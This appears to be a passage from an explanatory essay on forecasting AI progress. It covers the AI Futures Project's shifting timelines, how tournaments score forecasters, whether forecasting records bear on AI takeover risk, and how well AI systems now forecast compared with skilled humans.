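In November 2026 the whole team's estimates of the chance of TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

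The team moved its forecasts to later dates in 2025, partly because Kokotajlo thought the world was running somewhat behind the scenario and partly because Lifland corrected mistakes in the team's model. Meanwhile, Marcus complained in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that people had been building their world around a fantasy. He was right that the dates had slipped, but the team had never been confident of 2027, and within months its dates moved earlier again.

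AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the first move back to earlier dates. New models had kept to the faster trend in time horizons, and coding agents had become far more useful. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he reduced the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. If horizons double every four months, as he then estimated, that change of judgement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

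By August, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an Automated Coder was November 2027, and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland and colleagues gave 80% confidence ranges of January 2027 to April 2030 for Kokotajlo and June 2027 to October 2070 for Lifland. Hardly any outcome could show that Lifland's range was wrong, so events will test Kokotajlo's forecast much more severely. Starting in August, the team also assumed in its forecasts that nobody would slow development down. Its earlier forecasts were unclear about this, so a little of the recent move to earlier dates may come from a change in what the team was forecasting.

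FutureSearch is a rival forecasting company that predicts later dates than the team. It reports that the team drifted towards FutureSearch's later dates during 2025, but that Kokotajlo and Lifland abruptly returned to earlier ones in early 2026.

Kokotajlo's expected wait for AGI fell from about fifty years in 2018 to about four and a half in December 2022. In January 2026 it was about five years, which fits the common complaint that AGI always stays the same distance away, but it fell again later that year. Lifland moved his date earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025. A forecaster who keeps revising in one direction has probably been reacting too slowly to new evidence.

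Croxton reported that Sentinel moved its forecast just as abruptly in November 2026, from 2031 to about 2028. Both groups had just read METR's report on Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had reached it separately. Mowshowitz thinks that people who moved their dates that month were mostly making up for earlier failures, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing how fast their work was going. If he is right, even the forecasters who reached a sensible date reached it late. None of the new dates has arrived, so the revisions don't yet count as successes or failures.

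### How much a good record is worth

The tournament's four AI results all happened because language models improved faster than people expected, so the scores rest on less evidence than four independent results would provide. If the results were independent, multiplying each group's probabilities for them would give about 0.2% for the specialists and 0.003% for the superforecasters, favouring the specialists by about 65 to 1. If they amount to a single surprise, the ratio is nearer 2.5 to 1, which is only a modest reason to prefer the specialists next time.

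Scoring forecasts early also makes forecasters look too cautious. If AI reaches a score in 2026 that someone forecast for 2030, the forecast is already known to be too slow, but nobody can tell that it was too fast until 2030 arrives. Underestimates therefore show up first in any count made before the deadlines. Todd's comparison has this problem, since several of his questions ran to the end of 2026 or later. All of the AI Digest questions had reached their deadline, and the errors in forecasting test scores were much smaller, though those forecasters were also unusually bullish.

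Forecasters' track records give hardly any guidance on whether AI will take over. The Forecasting Research Institute compared how accurate the tournament's participants were on short-term questions with how much risk they saw by 2100, and the correlations, for AI and for other dangers, were all close to zero. So the superforecasters' failure to predict test scores is a poor reason to dismiss their estimate of extinction risk. Kokotajlo's success in predicting 2025 also doesn't show that he is right about what goals AI will have, since a person can foresee how fast AI will improve without knowing how it will behave.

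A poor record of forecasting AI progress matters more when someone's low estimate of risk depends on AGI being far away. Most of the sceptics in the 2023 study also expected AGI this century, so their low estimates didn't depend on that.

The next large batch of tournament questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. If he has, the superforecasters' forecast will be a far worse miss than any one of their forecasts of test scores.

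### AI that makes forecasts

AI systems can now make such forecasts themselves. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute found that the best ones were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, its forecasting test. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August AI held five of the top ten places, including first, in a competition run by the forecasting site Metaculus. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of these systems, but a year earlier he had written that AI couldn't compete, and he warns that such results are more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests. By November Alexander considered it settled that the specialised systems equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions, and he put general models such as ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind.

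Others were more doubtful about AI forecasting earlier in the year. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus results and other studies, reported that professional forecasters were still ahead of AI. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment objected to headlines about a February survey and argued for combining superforecasters with AI. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but its caution was reasonable at the time. Newer results have made much of it outdated.

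Alexander reports that AI forecasting systems, like human forecasters, have so far underestimated every year how fast AI would advance. The 5% chance of a Millennium problem being solved in 2026 came from top forecasters of both kinds. Some experts he spoke to, however, don't think anything is wrong with the forecasters' methods.

Takeover forecasts are also mostly conditional. They predict what would happen if AI automated its own research, or if governments didn't intervene. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI was significantly worse at forecasting conditional questions than ordinary ones. Experts told Alexander that AI had probably improved since then but was still behind the best superforecasters.

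The institute is studying this with Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on from there many times, then compare how often each outcome occurs with an AI's forecasts. These tests may show how much less accurate AI is on conditional questions.

AI forecasters can't make up for a lack of precedents. De Neufville thinks AI's great advantage is that it can do a week's research in half an hour and base almost every part of a forecast on how often similar things have happened before. It has hundreds of past elections and central bank decisions to draw on, but no AI has ever taken over the world, so even a much faster researcher would still have to decide which past events are comparable.
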